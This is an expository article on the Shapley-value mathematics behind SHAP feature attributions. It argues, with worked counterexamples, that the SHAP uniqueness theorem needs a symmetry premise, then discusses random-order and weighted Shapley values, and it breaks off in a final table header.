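# Symmetry as an unstated premise in the SHAP uniqueness theorem

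## What SHAP computes and what its uniqueness theorem says

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. It gives each input feature a positive or negative number, and these numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline output. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The paper had more than 29,000 Google Scholar citations by October 2025, according to *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from the University of Amsterdam.

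SHAP's arithmetic comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how players might share what they earn together. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a sharing rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Lundberg and Lee's main argument for this rule is a theorem that only the Shapley value has three simple properties one would want from an explanation. The theorem is false as they stated it, because other attributions also have the three properties. Its proof needs a fourth condition, symmetry, which requires that two features that contribute equally get equal credit.

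### A prediction as something to divide

In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) explained a model of 2,000 decision trees that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each explanation starts at a baseline, the model's expected output when nothing is known about the person. Each feature then raises or lowers the figure until it reaches the actual prediction. Across the explanations for many people, marital status was the strongest predictor, which suggested to Lundberg and Lee that many people had reported a joint income.

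Computing such pushes requires knowing what the model would output on partial information. The value function v(S) gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. Most models cannot run with blanks in their input, so someone has to choose a rule for filling them, for instance with fixed reference values or with values drawn from the data. SHAP uses a conditional expectation, the model's average output given the values of the known features. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call the value function often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. The question of uniqueness comes up only after v is chosen, and it concerns how to divide v among the features.

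Subtracting the baseline from every value makes v(∅) = 0, where ∅ is the empty set. If N is the set of all features, v(N) is then the prediction minus the baseline, which is the amount to divide among the features. For example, if the baseline is 0.2 and the prediction is 0.7, the amount to divide is 0.5.

### Marginal contributions and the Shapley value

The marginal contribution of feature i to a set S is the change in the value function when i joins the features already known, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). It usually depends on S. Van Batenburg uses a game with two features that shows this in the smallest possible space:

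v(∅) = 0, v(1) = v(2) = 1, v(12) = 3.

Here v(12) means the value of the set containing features 1 and 2. Each feature alone has value 1, and the pair has value 3. The interaction term is the remaining 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which neither feature contributes alone.

If feature 1 is revealed first, the output rises from 0 to 1, and revealing feature 2 then raises it to 3, so the attributions are (1, 2). If feature 2 is revealed first, they are (2, 1). In each order, the feature revealed last is credited with the whole interaction term. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives (1.5, 1.5), which splits the interaction term in half. If the interaction term were 0, both orders would give the same attributions.

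For n features there are n! orders, and the Shapley value of feature i is its marginal contribution averaged over all of them with equal weight:

φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

The sum runs over all orders, and P is the set of features that come before i in each order. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the number as a player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed coalition, or set of players.

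Many orders give feature i the same marginal contribution, because only the set of features before it matters and their sequence does not. One can therefore group the orders by that set. A set S can come first in |S|! sequences, where |S| is the number of its members; then comes i; then the remaining n − |S| − 1 features follow in any of (n − |S| − 1)! sequences. This gives the usual formula, a sum over every set S that does not contain i:

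φᵢ(v) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

In the game above, feature 1 can join the empty set or the set {2}, each with weight ½, which again gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5.

With two features all the weights are equal, so it takes at least three to see their effect. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, gives a game with three features in which each feature alone is worth 0, v(12) = 3, v(13) = 1, v(23) = 2 and v(123) = 3. Feature 2 contributes 0 to the empty set, 3 to {1}, 2 to {3} and 2 to {1, 3}. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so its Shapley value is 1.5. Features 1 and 3 get 1 and 0.5, and the three values add up to v(123) = 3. The Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory, weights the four sets equally. It gives the features 1.25, 1.75 and 0.75, which add up to 3.75 instead of 3.

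An exact computation needs the value of all 2ⁿ sets of features, which is more than a million sets for 20 features. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Beyond that, programs sample feature orders at random, use shortcuts for particular kinds of model, or solve a regression problem whose solution is the Shapley values.

### The three properties

Lundberg and Lee state their properties in terms of a simplified input x′, a list with one entry per feature, which is 1 if the feature is present in the input x and 0 if it is missing. A function hₓ turns any such list z′ into an input the model can process, and hₓ(x′) = x. In Van Batenburg's example, a photograph is cut into four blocks, and z′ = (0, 1, 1, 0) keeps blocks 2 and 3 and blacks out blocks 1 and 4. Each list picks out the set S of features marked 1, and v(S) is the model's output on that list minus its output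 on the list of all zeros.

An explanation, in their framework, is a simple function of such a list:

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ z′ᵢ

Here φ₀ is the baseline output and φᵢ is the attribution for feature i. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods produce explanations of this additive form, including LIME, which fits a simple model to the original one around a single prediction, and DeepLIFT, which compares a neural network's behaviour on the input and on a reference input. The three properties restrict the numbers φᵢ, which the additive form alone leaves unrestricted.

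Local accuracy is the requirement that

f(x) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ x′ᵢ

In words, the baseline output and the attributions add up to the prediction.

Missingness is the requirement that

x′ᵢ = 0 implies φᵢ = 0

Missingness requires that a feature absent from the simplified input get no credit. It does not apply to features that are present but ignored by the model, and it has no effect when every feature is present, as with a fully completed form. Lundberg and Lee note that all the earlier methods they discuss already satisfy it.

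Consistency compares two models, f and f′, on the same input. Write v and v′ for their value functions. Then

if v′(S ∪ {i}) − v′(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for every set S without i, then φᵢ(f′, x) ≥ φᵢ(f, x)

Consistency means that if a feature contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whichever other features are known, its attribution must be at least as large. Suppose a second model matches the two-feature game except that v(12) is 4 instead of 3. Feature 1's marginal contributions go from 1 and 2 to 1 and 3, so under consistency its attribution cannot fall. Its Shapley value rises from 1.5 to 2.

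The Shapley value has all three properties if we apply it to the features present in x′ and give the others 0. The marginal contributions add up to v(N) in any order of adding the features, so their averages over all orders do too. An average with fixed positive weights cannot go down when none of the numbers in it goes down. It is harder to prove that no other attribution method has all three properties.

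### Theorem 1 and its use

Lundberg and Lee claim in Theorem 1 that, for a given function hₓ, only one explanation of the additive form has local accuracy, missingness and consistency, and that its attributions are the Shapley values.

The formula printed with the theorem contains an error unrelated to symmetry. Its weights are for sets that do not contain feature i, but the sets in the sum already contain i. Van Batenburg tried it on a case with two present features, one missing feature and a prediction 2 above the baseline. The printed formula gives the two present features 0.5 each, which violates local accuracy. The correct formula is the one for sets given earlier, applied to the features present in x′.

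Lundberg and Lee conclude from the theorem that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy, consistency or both. LIME weights some variations of the input more than others, and its designers chose the weights by rule of thumb. Because the result is generally not the Shapley value, Lundberg and Lee infer that LIME violates at least one of the two properties, and they derive the weights that would fix this. In their 2016 paper, they explained a decision tree that used ten features, and LIME's standard weights reversed the direction of some estimated effects. DeepLIFT already has local accuracy and missingness, so they take the theorem to mean that it can gain consistency only by moving to Shapley values, and they adapt it accordingly.

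The argument for SHAP relies heavily on uniqueness because there is no known correct attribution to check a method against, such as the true share of a prediction that belongs to marital status. The available methods also disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. With a uniqueness theorem, one can choose the properties first and let them determine the method. Van Batenburg points out that a user then only has to judge the properties and need not understand the formula. This works only if no other attribution has all three properties. Otherwise, a method can depart from the Shapley value without violating any of them.

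Papers still state the theorem with three properties. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) repeats it as a theorem from Lundberg and Lee's paper. Sarpong and Commey include it in their catalogue of results and refer to the original for the proof.

### Young's theorem and the missing axiom

Lundberg and Lee did not prove Theorem 1 from the ground up. They took it over from game theory, chiefly from a theorem that the game theorist Peyton Young published in 1985. Young's theorem concerns rules for dividing v(N) among the players of a game, and it singles out the Shapley value as the only rule with these properties:

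- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N).
- Strong monotonicity: if a player's marginal contributions are all at least as large in one game as in another, so is the player's share.
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every set S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ = φⱼ.

In the game with v(1) = v(2) = 1 and v(12) = 3, symmetry and efficiency determine the answer. The two features are interchangeable, so each must get 1.5.

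Shapley's 1953 theorem used a longer list of conditions: efficiency, symmetry, the null-player property (a player who never contributes anything gets 0) and linearity (the shares for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the shares). Young replaced the null-player property and linearity with a single condition on marginal contributions. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982), a working paper, gives an early version of the result that covers only games in which two separate groups never lose value by joining. The 1985 theorem covers all games. SHAP needs that generality because a model's output may well go down when another feature becomes known.

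Young's working paper uses the name symmetry for a condition that is, strictly, anonymity, under which renaming the players renames their shares and changes nothing else. Anonymity implies symmetry, since swapping two interchangeable players leaves the game unchanged. Pintér's proof uses only symmetry, so the theorem holds with either condition. In a later variant, *Individual contribution and just compensation* (Young, 1988) replaces strong monotonicity with the "marginality principle", under which a player's share may depend only on that player's own contributions. This variant also assumes symmetry and efficiency.

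Side by side, the two lists of conditions look like this:

| Young's theorem | SHAP's Theorem 1 |
|---|---|
| efficiency | local accuracy |
| strong monotonicity | consistency |
| symmetry | none |
| none | missingness |

Missingness sets the absent features aside so that the present ones can act as the players in Young's theorem. It does not constrain how those players share v(N), so it cannot replace the symmetry premise.

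In 2016, Lundberg and Lee listed symmetry, which Young also assumes, as one of their three assumptions, together with efficiency and monotonicity. With those assumptions, their appeal to Young was sound. In 2017 they dropped symmetry as redundant, arguing that consistency already implies it, and gave a short derivation in the supplementary material. The derivation is wrong, and van Batenburg has constructed an attribution that has all three SHAP properties but gives unequal credit to two features that contribute equally.

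## Why consistency does not imply symmetry

### The claim in 2016 and in 2017

In 2016, Lundberg and Lee listed symmetry as one of three assumptions, stating it for two features that contribute equally. Young used a stronger condition, anonymity, but the uniqueness result holds with either. Lundberg and Lee warned that breaking any of the three assumptions could lead to confusing behaviour.

The 2017 paper drops symmetry from the list of axioms. Just after Theorem 1, Lundberg and Lee write that Young's result uses two axioms similar to theirs and "a final property that we show to be redundant in this setting". They do not name the property, which is symmetry, and they cite the supplementary material for the proof.

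If consistency implied symmetry, the case for SHAP would be stronger, because anyone who accepted the three properties would also have to accept equal credit for equal contributions.

NIPS, which published Lundberg and Lee's paper, also put the peer reviews online. None of the three reviewers mentions symmetry, although one read the supplement closely enough to find a mistake in its algorithm for models that output the largest of their inputs. With inputs 10 and 6 and reference values 9 and 0, the right attributions are 1 and 0, but the algorithm gives the second input 3. The same reviewer called the proof for Kernel SHAP, the regression method for computing Shapley values, incomplete and hastily written. According to a later note in the same review, Lundberg and Lee had corrected the issues. Another reviewer judged the paper technically sound, "with detailed proofs".

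### What consistency leaves open

The inequality that defines consistency has the same feature i on both sides, so it compares one feature's attribution across two models, whereas symmetry concerns two features in the same model.

If a feature has the same marginal contributions in two models, the consistency inequality holds in both directions, so the feature's attribution must be the same in both. For a given input, then, a feature's attribution can depend only on the list of its own marginal contributions. Let F₁ be the function that turns feature 1's list into its attribution, and F₂ the corresponding function for feature 2. Consistency requires that neither function falls when entries in its list rise, but it does not require F₁ and F₂ to be the same function.

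In the game with v(1) = v(2) = 1 and v(12) = 3, both features have the same list of contributions, 1 when joining the empty set and 2 when joining the other feature. Symmetry requires F₁(1, 2) = F₂(1, 2). But F₁ could return the first entry and F₂ the second, and neither function would decrease when its entries increase. The attributions would then be 1 and 2.

Consistency alone permits constant attributions, such as 5 for feature 1 and 7 for feature 2 in every model. Local accuracy excludes these, but it constrains only the sum of the attributions, and the pair (1, 2) has the required sum of 3.

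### The step that exchanges two features

The supplement's derivation goes wrong where it swaps i and j. Van Batenburg places the mistake right before equation 9, where Lundberg and Lee claim that swapping the two features gives the required result. Aaron Fisher's comment *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, published on a personal website, places it at line 9 of the same proof.

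An argument by exchange can be set out as follows. Let i and j be two features that contribute equally, and let v* be the value function we get by swapping their names, so that i plays j's old part and j plays i's. The argument then needs two equalities:

φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v*) and φⱼ(v*) = φⱼ(v)

The equality on the right holds because v* and v are the same function, so any rule must give them the same attributions. Swapping i and j does not affect sets that contain both features or neither. It also does not change the value of a set that contains exactly one of them, because i and j contribute equally.

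The equality on the left does not follow from consistency, because it relates the attribution of i to that of j, and consistency never relates the attributions of two different features. To justify it, we have to assume anonymity, which means that swapping the names of two features also swaps their attributions.

Fisher writes that the line follows only under an implicit anonymity condition, while van Batenburg writes that the swap requires the symmetry axiom itself. Both are right. When i and j contribute equally, v* = v, so assuming the equality on the left amounts to assuming the conclusion, φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).

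Here φ stands for any attribution rule, including rules that treat feature 1 differently from feature 2, so relabeling the features can change the attributions. The mistake is easy to make because mathematicians often relabel variables, and doing so is usually harmless. For example, a statement that holds for all i and j still holds after i and j are swapped.

Such a rule can be sensible. Fisher gives the example of a doctor who estimates the probability that an arm is broken from a physical exam and an X-ray. The exam may change the estimate a great deal if it comes first but not at all if it comes after the X-ray. Doctors almost always do the exam first, so it may be reasonable to credit the exam with what it contributes at that point. This explanation depends on knowing which feature is the exam. If we swap the features' names but still reveal the same name first, the X-ray comes first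 and the attributions change.

### Anonymity is stronger than symmetry

Suppose the features differ, with v(1) = 1, v(2) = 0 and v(12) = 3. Feature 1 contributes 1 alone and 3 after feature 2, so its Shapley value is the average, 2, and feature 2 gets the remaining 1. Swapping the two features' names gives v(1) = 0, v(2) = 1 and v(12) = 3, and the Shapley values swap too, from (2, 1) to (1, 2), as anonymity requires.

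Revealing feature 1 first in both games gives attributions of (1, 2) in the original game and (0, 3) in the renamed one. Anonymity would require (2, 1) in the renamed game. Symmetry does not apply to either game, because the two features contribute unequally in both.

Anonymity therefore covers more cases than symmetry, and Fisher cites a 2008 book by Peters for the point that it is the stronger condition. A rule for two features that has symmetry without anonymity is easy to construct:

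- If v(1) = v(2), split v(12) equally.
- Otherwise, reveal feature 1 first and credit each feature with its marginal contribution.

This rule always gives equal features equal credit, so it has symmetry, and it also has local accuracy. It lacks anonymity because, in the two games above, it assigns the same credit as the rule that always reveals feature 1 first.

It also violates consistency. In the game with v(1) = v(2) = 1 and v(12) = 3, feature 1 contributes 1 on its own and 2 when added to feature 2, and its attribution is 1.5. If v(2) drops to 0, these contributions become 1 and 3, but the attribution falls to 1. Any rule that has local accuracy and symmetry but lacks anonymity must violate consistency. This is because Young's theorem holds with either symmetry or anonymity, so a rule with local accuracy, consistency and symmetry must be the Shapley value, which has anonymity. Symmetry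 and anonymity are therefore equivalent for rules with local accuracy and consistency, and adding either one to SHAP's three properties repairs Theorem 1.

### The fixed-order counterexample

To refute the claim that consistency implies symmetry, we need a rule that has all three of SHAP's properties and still gives unequal credit to equal features. The simplest such rule uses a single order of the features, which we choose before looking at any model. For each prediction, we reveal the present features in that order and credit each with the change in the value function when it appears. Absent features get 0.

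The proofs are short:

- Local accuracy: with three features, the attributions are v(1), v(12) − v(1) and v(123) − v(12). The intermediate values cancel and the sum is v(123). The same cancellation works for any number of features.
- Missingness: the rule gives absent features 0 by definition.
- Consistency: let P be the set of present features that come before i. The attribution of i is v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P). Both models in the comparison have the same input and the same order, so P is the same for both. If i contributes at least as much in the second model to every set, it contributes at least as much to P, and so its attribution is at least as large.

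The proof of consistency depends on fixing the order in advance. Suppose we instead started with whichever of two features has the larger value alone. With v(1) = 1, v(2) = 2 and v(12) = 5, feature 2 goes first and feature 1 gets 5 − 2 = 3. If v(1) rises to 2.5, feature 1 contributes more than before to the empty set and the same to {2}, so consistency requires that its attribution not fall. But feature 1 now goes first, and its attribution falls to 2.5.

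A fixed-order rule violates symmetry in the game v(1) = v(2) = 1, v(12) = 3. Van Batenburg defines the rule by starting from the full set of present features and removing them one at a time. Removing feature 1 lowers the value from 3 to 1, and then removing feature 2 lowers it from 1 to 0. The attributions are (2, 1), the same as if feature 2 had been added first, even though the two features contribute equally.

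*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives a more lopsided case. The model multiplies three features, x₁x₂x₃, and all three equal 1 in the input being explained. In the data, each feature is independently 1 with a small probability ε and 0 otherwise. The value function is the average output given the known features. It is ε³ with no features known, ε² with one, ε with two, and 1 with all three.

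Take ε = 0.01 and reveal the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃. The average output goes from 0.000001 to 0.0001, then to 0.01, then to 1:

| Feature | Attribution in the fixed order | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.000099 | 0.333333 |
| x₂ | 0.0099 | 0.333333 |
| x₃ | 0.99 | 0.333333 |

Both columns add up to 0.999999, the prediction minus the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi round the fixed-order attributions to 0, 0 and 1 and the Shapley values to a third each. Knowing that x₁ and x₂ are 1 barely raises the average prediction, because x₃ is still almost certainly 0, so the last feature gets nearly all the attribution. Reversing the order would give x₁ the 0.99 instead. Each of the six possible orders gives a different attribution, and all six rules satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Any weighted average of these rules also satisfies all three properties.

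Lundberg and Lee introduce SHAP values with a diagram that adds features in a single order, moving from the baseline to the prediction one feature at a time. SHAP averages the change from adding each feature over all orders, but a method that used the same single order for every model, without averaging, would also satisfy the three properties.

Lundberg and Lee infer that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. Because consistency does not imply symmetry, this inference holds only for methods that give equal credit to features that contribute equally.

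The counterexample depends on the fixed-order rule keeping both local accuracy and consistency. Deep SHAP, the adaptation of DeepLIFT in the 2017 paper, also gives unequal credit to equal features, but it cannot serve as a counterexample to Theorem 1 because it violates consistency as well as symmetry. It applies the Shapley value to a neural network layer by layer, so its attributions can depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the product x₁x₂x₃ with all features equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, Deep SHAP gives the features 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, they get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The two networks compute the same function, so every feature has the same marginal contributions in both, and consistency would require it to get the same attribution in both.

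### Who found the error

An explainer included the missing condition before anyone on record had objected to its absence. Pei (2018), in *Shapley, LIME and SHAP*, describes the SHAP paper as resting on efficiency, monotonicity and "invariance under permutation", another name for anonymity. This accurately describes Young's theorem, which Pei cites, but the 2017 paper does not list the invariance property, and Pei does not mention the difference. The post calls efficiency and monotonicity meaningful for feature attribution but does not discuss whether the invariance is.

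In the February 2020 version of their paper, Sundararajan and Najmi write that the claim about symmetry "is incorrect" and give the product example as a counterexample, but they do not say where the proof fails. The counterexample is in an appendix on earlier axiomatic results. The paper is mainly about a different weakness in the uniqueness argument, which is that there are many possible choices of value function.

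Fisher's comment deals only with the theorem. It is undated, but it uses COVID-19 screening as an example and cites work from 2020. Fisher identifies the faulty line, proves that attributions computed in a fixed feature order satisfy local accuracy and consistency, and extends the result to weighted combinations of orders. Fisher sets missingness aside by assuming that every feature is present, then shows in an appendix that the argument still holds when some are absent.

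Fisher contacted the SHAP authors and reports several helpful discussions with them while writing the comment, thanking Scott Lundberg by name in the acknowledgements. Fisher does not say whether Lundberg or Lee accepted the correction, but does mention, in connection with the misprinted formula in Theorem 1, that they had published an errata document.

Van Batenburg's thesis followed in October 2025. It checks all three properties, including missingness, in separate lemmas, then proves a corrected theorem with symmetry among its premises. Another purpose of the thesis is to supply the full proofs that the 2017 paper lacks.

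### Recent papers that repeat the theorem

Also in October 2025, *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* used Shapley values to measure how much AI models rely on the video, the question and the answer options when answering questions about videos. It presents two lists of properties. The first is Shapley's own, which includes symmetry, and the paper correctly describes the Shapley value as the only rule that satisfies it. The second consists of local accuracy, missingness and consistency, and the paper cites Lundberg & Lee (2017) for the claim that the attribution satisfying these properties is the Shapley value.

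The uniqueness claim is correctly attributed to Lundberg and Lee, but it is false. The features in this study are video frames and words, and frames have a natural order. One could reveal the frames as they occur in the video, then the question, then the answer options, and use that order for every prediction. The resulting attributions would have the same three properties, but their scores for video and text could be quite different from the Shapley values. This weakens the reason for preferring Shapley values to the alternatives, but it does not invalidate the paper's measurements, which are sampled estimates of those values and do not depend on the uniqueness claim.

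Sarpong and Commey state the theorem more formally in their 2026 survey. They write that "a single triple of axioms" forces any additive method to coincide with Shapley values. For a fixed value function, their numbered result gives the Shapley value as the unique solution satisfying local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Symmetry appears just before this, in their list of Shapley's 1953 axioms. They also sketch the proof of Shapley's theorem, which considers a game that is worth 1 when all the members of some group are present and 0 otherwise. Symmetry and efficiency together give each member an equal share. Their three-property result has no premise that could establish these equal shares.

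The survey's running example is enough to refute the result. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the input is (1, 1), and missing features take the value 0. Each feature alone is worth 0 and the pair is worth 1. Sarpong and Commey report Shapley values of ½ and ½. Revealing x₁ before x₂ gives attributions of 0 and 1.

The survey also defines missingness differently, giving a feature 0 when its value equals its baseline value. The fixed-order rule satisfies this version too when missing features take their baseline values, because revealing a feature already at its baseline changes nothing. In the example, both features differ from the baseline, so the condition applies to neither. The attribution (0, 1) therefore meets all the premises of the survey's result.

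## Averaging over feature orders with unequal weights

A fixed order puts all the weight on one sequence of features, and the Shapley value puts equal weight on all n! of them. A random-order value may use any weights. To define one, choose a probability p(r) for every order r, with none negative and a total of 1. Feature i then gets

φᵢ(v) = Σ p(r) [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here P is again the set of features that come before i in the order r.

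Each feature order gives an attribution rule with the three SHAP properties, and averaging these rules preserves the properties. The probabilities sum to 1, so the attributions still add up to v(N). No probability is negative, so a feature's average cannot fall unless one of its marginal contributions falls. Absent features still get 0.

The probabilities can depend on the input, since consistency compares two models on the same input. A rule could use one set of probabilities for adults and another for children and still be consistent. The probabilities should not depend on the model, for the same reason that a fixed order has to be chosen in advance.

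### A screening example

Fisher illustrates the choice of weights with a hypothetical analyst who estimates the probability that a health-care worker has COVID-19. The analyst has three facts: the worker has no dry cough (A), has a fever (B) and has a positive nasal swab (C). Fisher made up the analyst's estimates for every subset of the facts:

| Facts known | Estimate | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0 |
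| A | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| A, B | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| A, C | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| B, C | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| A, B, C | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The amount to divide is 0.88. Each order of learning the facts divides it differently:

| Order | No cough (A) | Fever (B) | Swab (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| B, A, C | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| A, C, B | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
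| B, C, A | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| C, A, B | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| C, B, A | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.033 | 0.072 | 0.842 |

Fever raises the estimate by 0.10 if the analyst learns of it before the swab result, but only by 0.03 or 0.05 after it, when the estimate is already close to 1. The Shapley value averages over both situations, and a third of its weight goes to orders that begin with the swab. Fisher points out, however, that a clinic may rarely take a swab before checking for fever and cough. An analyst who knows this might give those orders less weight.

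If the swab always comes last, the attributions are −0.05, 0.10 and 0.83. They also add up to 0.88, and fever gets about 40% more than its Shapley value. Fisher argues that equal weights can understate the practical value of the cheap early checks.

An average always lies within the range of the numbers averaged, so whatever the weights, every random-order value gives the swab between 0.79 and 0.88 and fever between 0.03 and 0.10. The swab always gets the most credit, and the missing cough always counts against infection. The size of fever's contribution is much less certain, since its largest possible value is more than three times its smallest.

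### Interaction terms go to the feature that comes last

The effect of the weights is easier to see after breaking v into interaction terms. A set's interaction term is its value minus the interaction terms of all its smaller subsets. A single feature's term is the value of that feature alone. The economist John Harsanyi introduced these terms in 1959 and called them dividends (Dehez, 2015, *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*).

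In Fisher's example, the terms for the single facts are −0.05, 0.10 and 0.86. The term for cough and fever is 0 because together they move the estimate by exactly the sum of their separate effects. The term for cough and swab is 0.02, as is the term for all three facts. The term for fever and swab is −0.07 because fever and a positive swab give partly the same information.

In larger sets, as in pairs, the member revealed last receives the whole interaction term. When we average over orders, feature i's share of the term is the probability that i comes last among the members of the set. A swab that always comes last receives all of its interaction terms, which gives 0.86 + 0.02 − 0.07 + 0.02 = 0.83.

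Every random-order value is therefore a way to divide interaction terms, but some ways to divide them are not random-order values. Suppose a rule gives feature 1 the whole interaction term of features 1 and 2, the whole term of features 1 and 3, and none of the term of all three. No probabilities on orders can produce this rule, because feature 1 would always have to come after 2 and 3, and would then receive the whole term of all three.

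The rule also violates consistency. If v(1) rises by 1 and feature 1's other marginal contributions stay the same, the terms for the two pairs that include feature 1 each fall by 1 and the term for all three features rises by 1. Feature 1 gains 1 from its own term and loses 2 from the pairs, so its attribution falls by 1.

### Weighted Shapley values

Choosing n! probabilities is impractical for more than a few features. Shapley proposed a much smaller family in his 1953 doctoral thesis, and Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On Weighted Shapley Values*, developed its theory. Each feature has a positive weight wᵢ, and the features in a set divide its interaction term in proportion to their weights:

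φᵢ(v) = Σ [wᵢ / w(S)] × Δ(S)

The sum runs over the sets S that contain i, where Δ(S) is the interaction term of S and w(S) is the total weight of its members. If the weights are equal, each member's share is 1/|S| and the sum is the Shapley value.

Suppose cough and fever have weight 1 and the swab has weight 2. Fever and swab split their term of −0.07 in the ratio 1:2, into −0.0233 and −0.0467. Cough and swab split 0.02 into 0.0067 and 0.0133. The three-way term of 0.02 splits into 0.005, 0.005 and 0.01. The attributions are then

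- no cough: −0.05 + 0.0067 + 0.005 ≈ −0.038
- fever: 0.10 − 0.0233 + 0.005 ≈ 0.082
- swab: 0.86 + 0.0133 − 0.0467 + 0.01 ≈ 0.837

and they add up to 0.88 before rounding.

Kalai and Samet show that averaging over random feature orders gives the same numbers if each order is drawn from back to front. One draws the last feature with probability proportional to its weight, then the next-to-last from the remaining features in the same way, and so on to the first. Here the swab comes last with probability 2/4, and cough and fever each with probability 1/4. If fever comes last, the swab comes second with probability 2/3 and cough with probability 1/3. The two orders that end with the swab therefore have probability 1/4 each, the two with the swab in the middle 1/6 each, and the two that begin with it 1/12 each. Averaging the rows of the table with these probabilities gives −0.038, 0.082 and 0.837.

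The definitions agree because the first member of a set S to be drawn comes last among S in the finished order, and so receives the interaction term of S. All members of S are still available at that draw, so that member is i with probability wᵢ/w(S), the same share as in the formula.

It matters that the drawing starts from the end. If we use the same weights but choose the first feature first, the attributions change:

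| Rule | No cough | Fever | Swab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −0.033 | 0.072 | 0.842 |
| Weights 1, 1, 2, drawn from the end | −0.038 | 0.082 | 0.837 |
| Weights 1, 1, 2, drawn from the front | −0.028 | 0.062 | 0.847 |
| Swab always last | −0.050 | 0.100 | 0.830 |

Kalai and Samet treat the values produced by drawing features from the front of the order as a separate family, suited to sharing costs. They find that this family and the one produced by drawing from the back have essentially only the Shapley value in common. When an author calls an attribution "weighted", it helps to check whether the weights apply to drawing from the front or from the back.

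The table also shows that a weight does not measure importance. Doubling the swab's weight lowers its attribution from 0.842 to 0.837, because the swab takes a larger share of its negative term with fever. Dehez credits Guillermo Owen with noticing this effect in 1968 and calls it embarrassing for anyone who reads weights as players' relative importance. Only convex games, in which a player's marginal contribution never shrinks as the set it joins grows, guarantee that raising a player's weight won't lower its payoff. Fisher's example is not convex, since fever contributes less once the swab is in. A larger weight makes a feature more likely to come late in the order, when it may have little left to contribute.

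Dehez interprets a whole-number weight wᵢ as the number of tokens feature i has in an urn. All the tokens are drawn one by one, and a feature enters the order when its last token is drawn. If the swab has weight 2 and the other two features have weight 1, 6 of the 12 distinguishable sequences end with a swab token. A feature with weight 2 thus behaves like a feature with two parts that is known only when both parts are available, as a swab needs both a sample and a laboratory result.

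Positive weights give every order a positive probability, so they can approach the rule that always puts the swab last but never reach it. With weights 1, 1 and 100, the swab gets 0.830 to three decimals. Kalai and Samet include the limiting cases by sorting the features into ranked classes. If a set has members from several classes, only those in the highest class share its interaction term, in proportion to their weights. If the swab is alone in the higher class, it always comes last. Putting every feature in its own class gives a fixed order, so the simplest counterexample to SHAP's theorem is a weighted Shapley value in this wider sense.

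### Counting the random-order values

The random-order values for n features form a family of dimension (n − 2)·2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1, so specifying one takes that many independent numbers. That is 1 number for two features, 5 for three and 17 for four.

To derive it, picture a network with one node for every set of features and an arrow from S to S ∪ {i} for every feature i outside S. An order is a path from the empty set to N. Send one unit of flow along these paths, dividing it according to the probabilities p(r). The flow on the arrow from S to S ∪ {i}, written qᵢ(S), is the total probability of the orders in which the features before i are exactly those in S. Grouping the orders this way turns the definition into

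φᵢ(v) = Σ qᵢ(S) [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over the sets S without i. The probabilities affect the attributions only through the flows. Two different flows always give two different rules: if v is 1 on the set S ∪ {i} and 0 on all others, the attribution of i is exactly qᵢ(S), so we can read every flow off the attributions.

Each of the n features can join 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets, so there are n·2ⁿ⁻¹ arrows. The flow out of the empty set must be 1, and at each of the 2ⁿ − 2 sets between the empty set and N, the flow in must equal the flow out. These are 2ⁿ − 1 independent equations, and they already guarantee that one unit arrives at N. Subtracting gives

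n·2ⁿ⁻¹ − (2ⁿ − 1) = (n − 2)·2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1

Requiring flows to be nonnegative does not reduce the dimension. The Shapley value sends a positive flow along every arrow, so a small enough change in any direction the equations permit keeps every flow positive. Any nonnegative flow that satisfies the equations also comes from some probabilities on orders. To construct them, we start at the empty set and, at each set, choose the next arrow with probability proportional to its flow. The resulting random path has the original flow.

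Counting by interaction terms gives the same number. The features in each set split its term into shares that add up to 1, so a set of k features has k − 1 free shares. Four features form six pairs, four triples and one set of four, which gives 6 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 17.

| Features | Free numbers in the order probabilities (n! − 1) | Dimension of random-order values | Dimension of weighted Shapley values |
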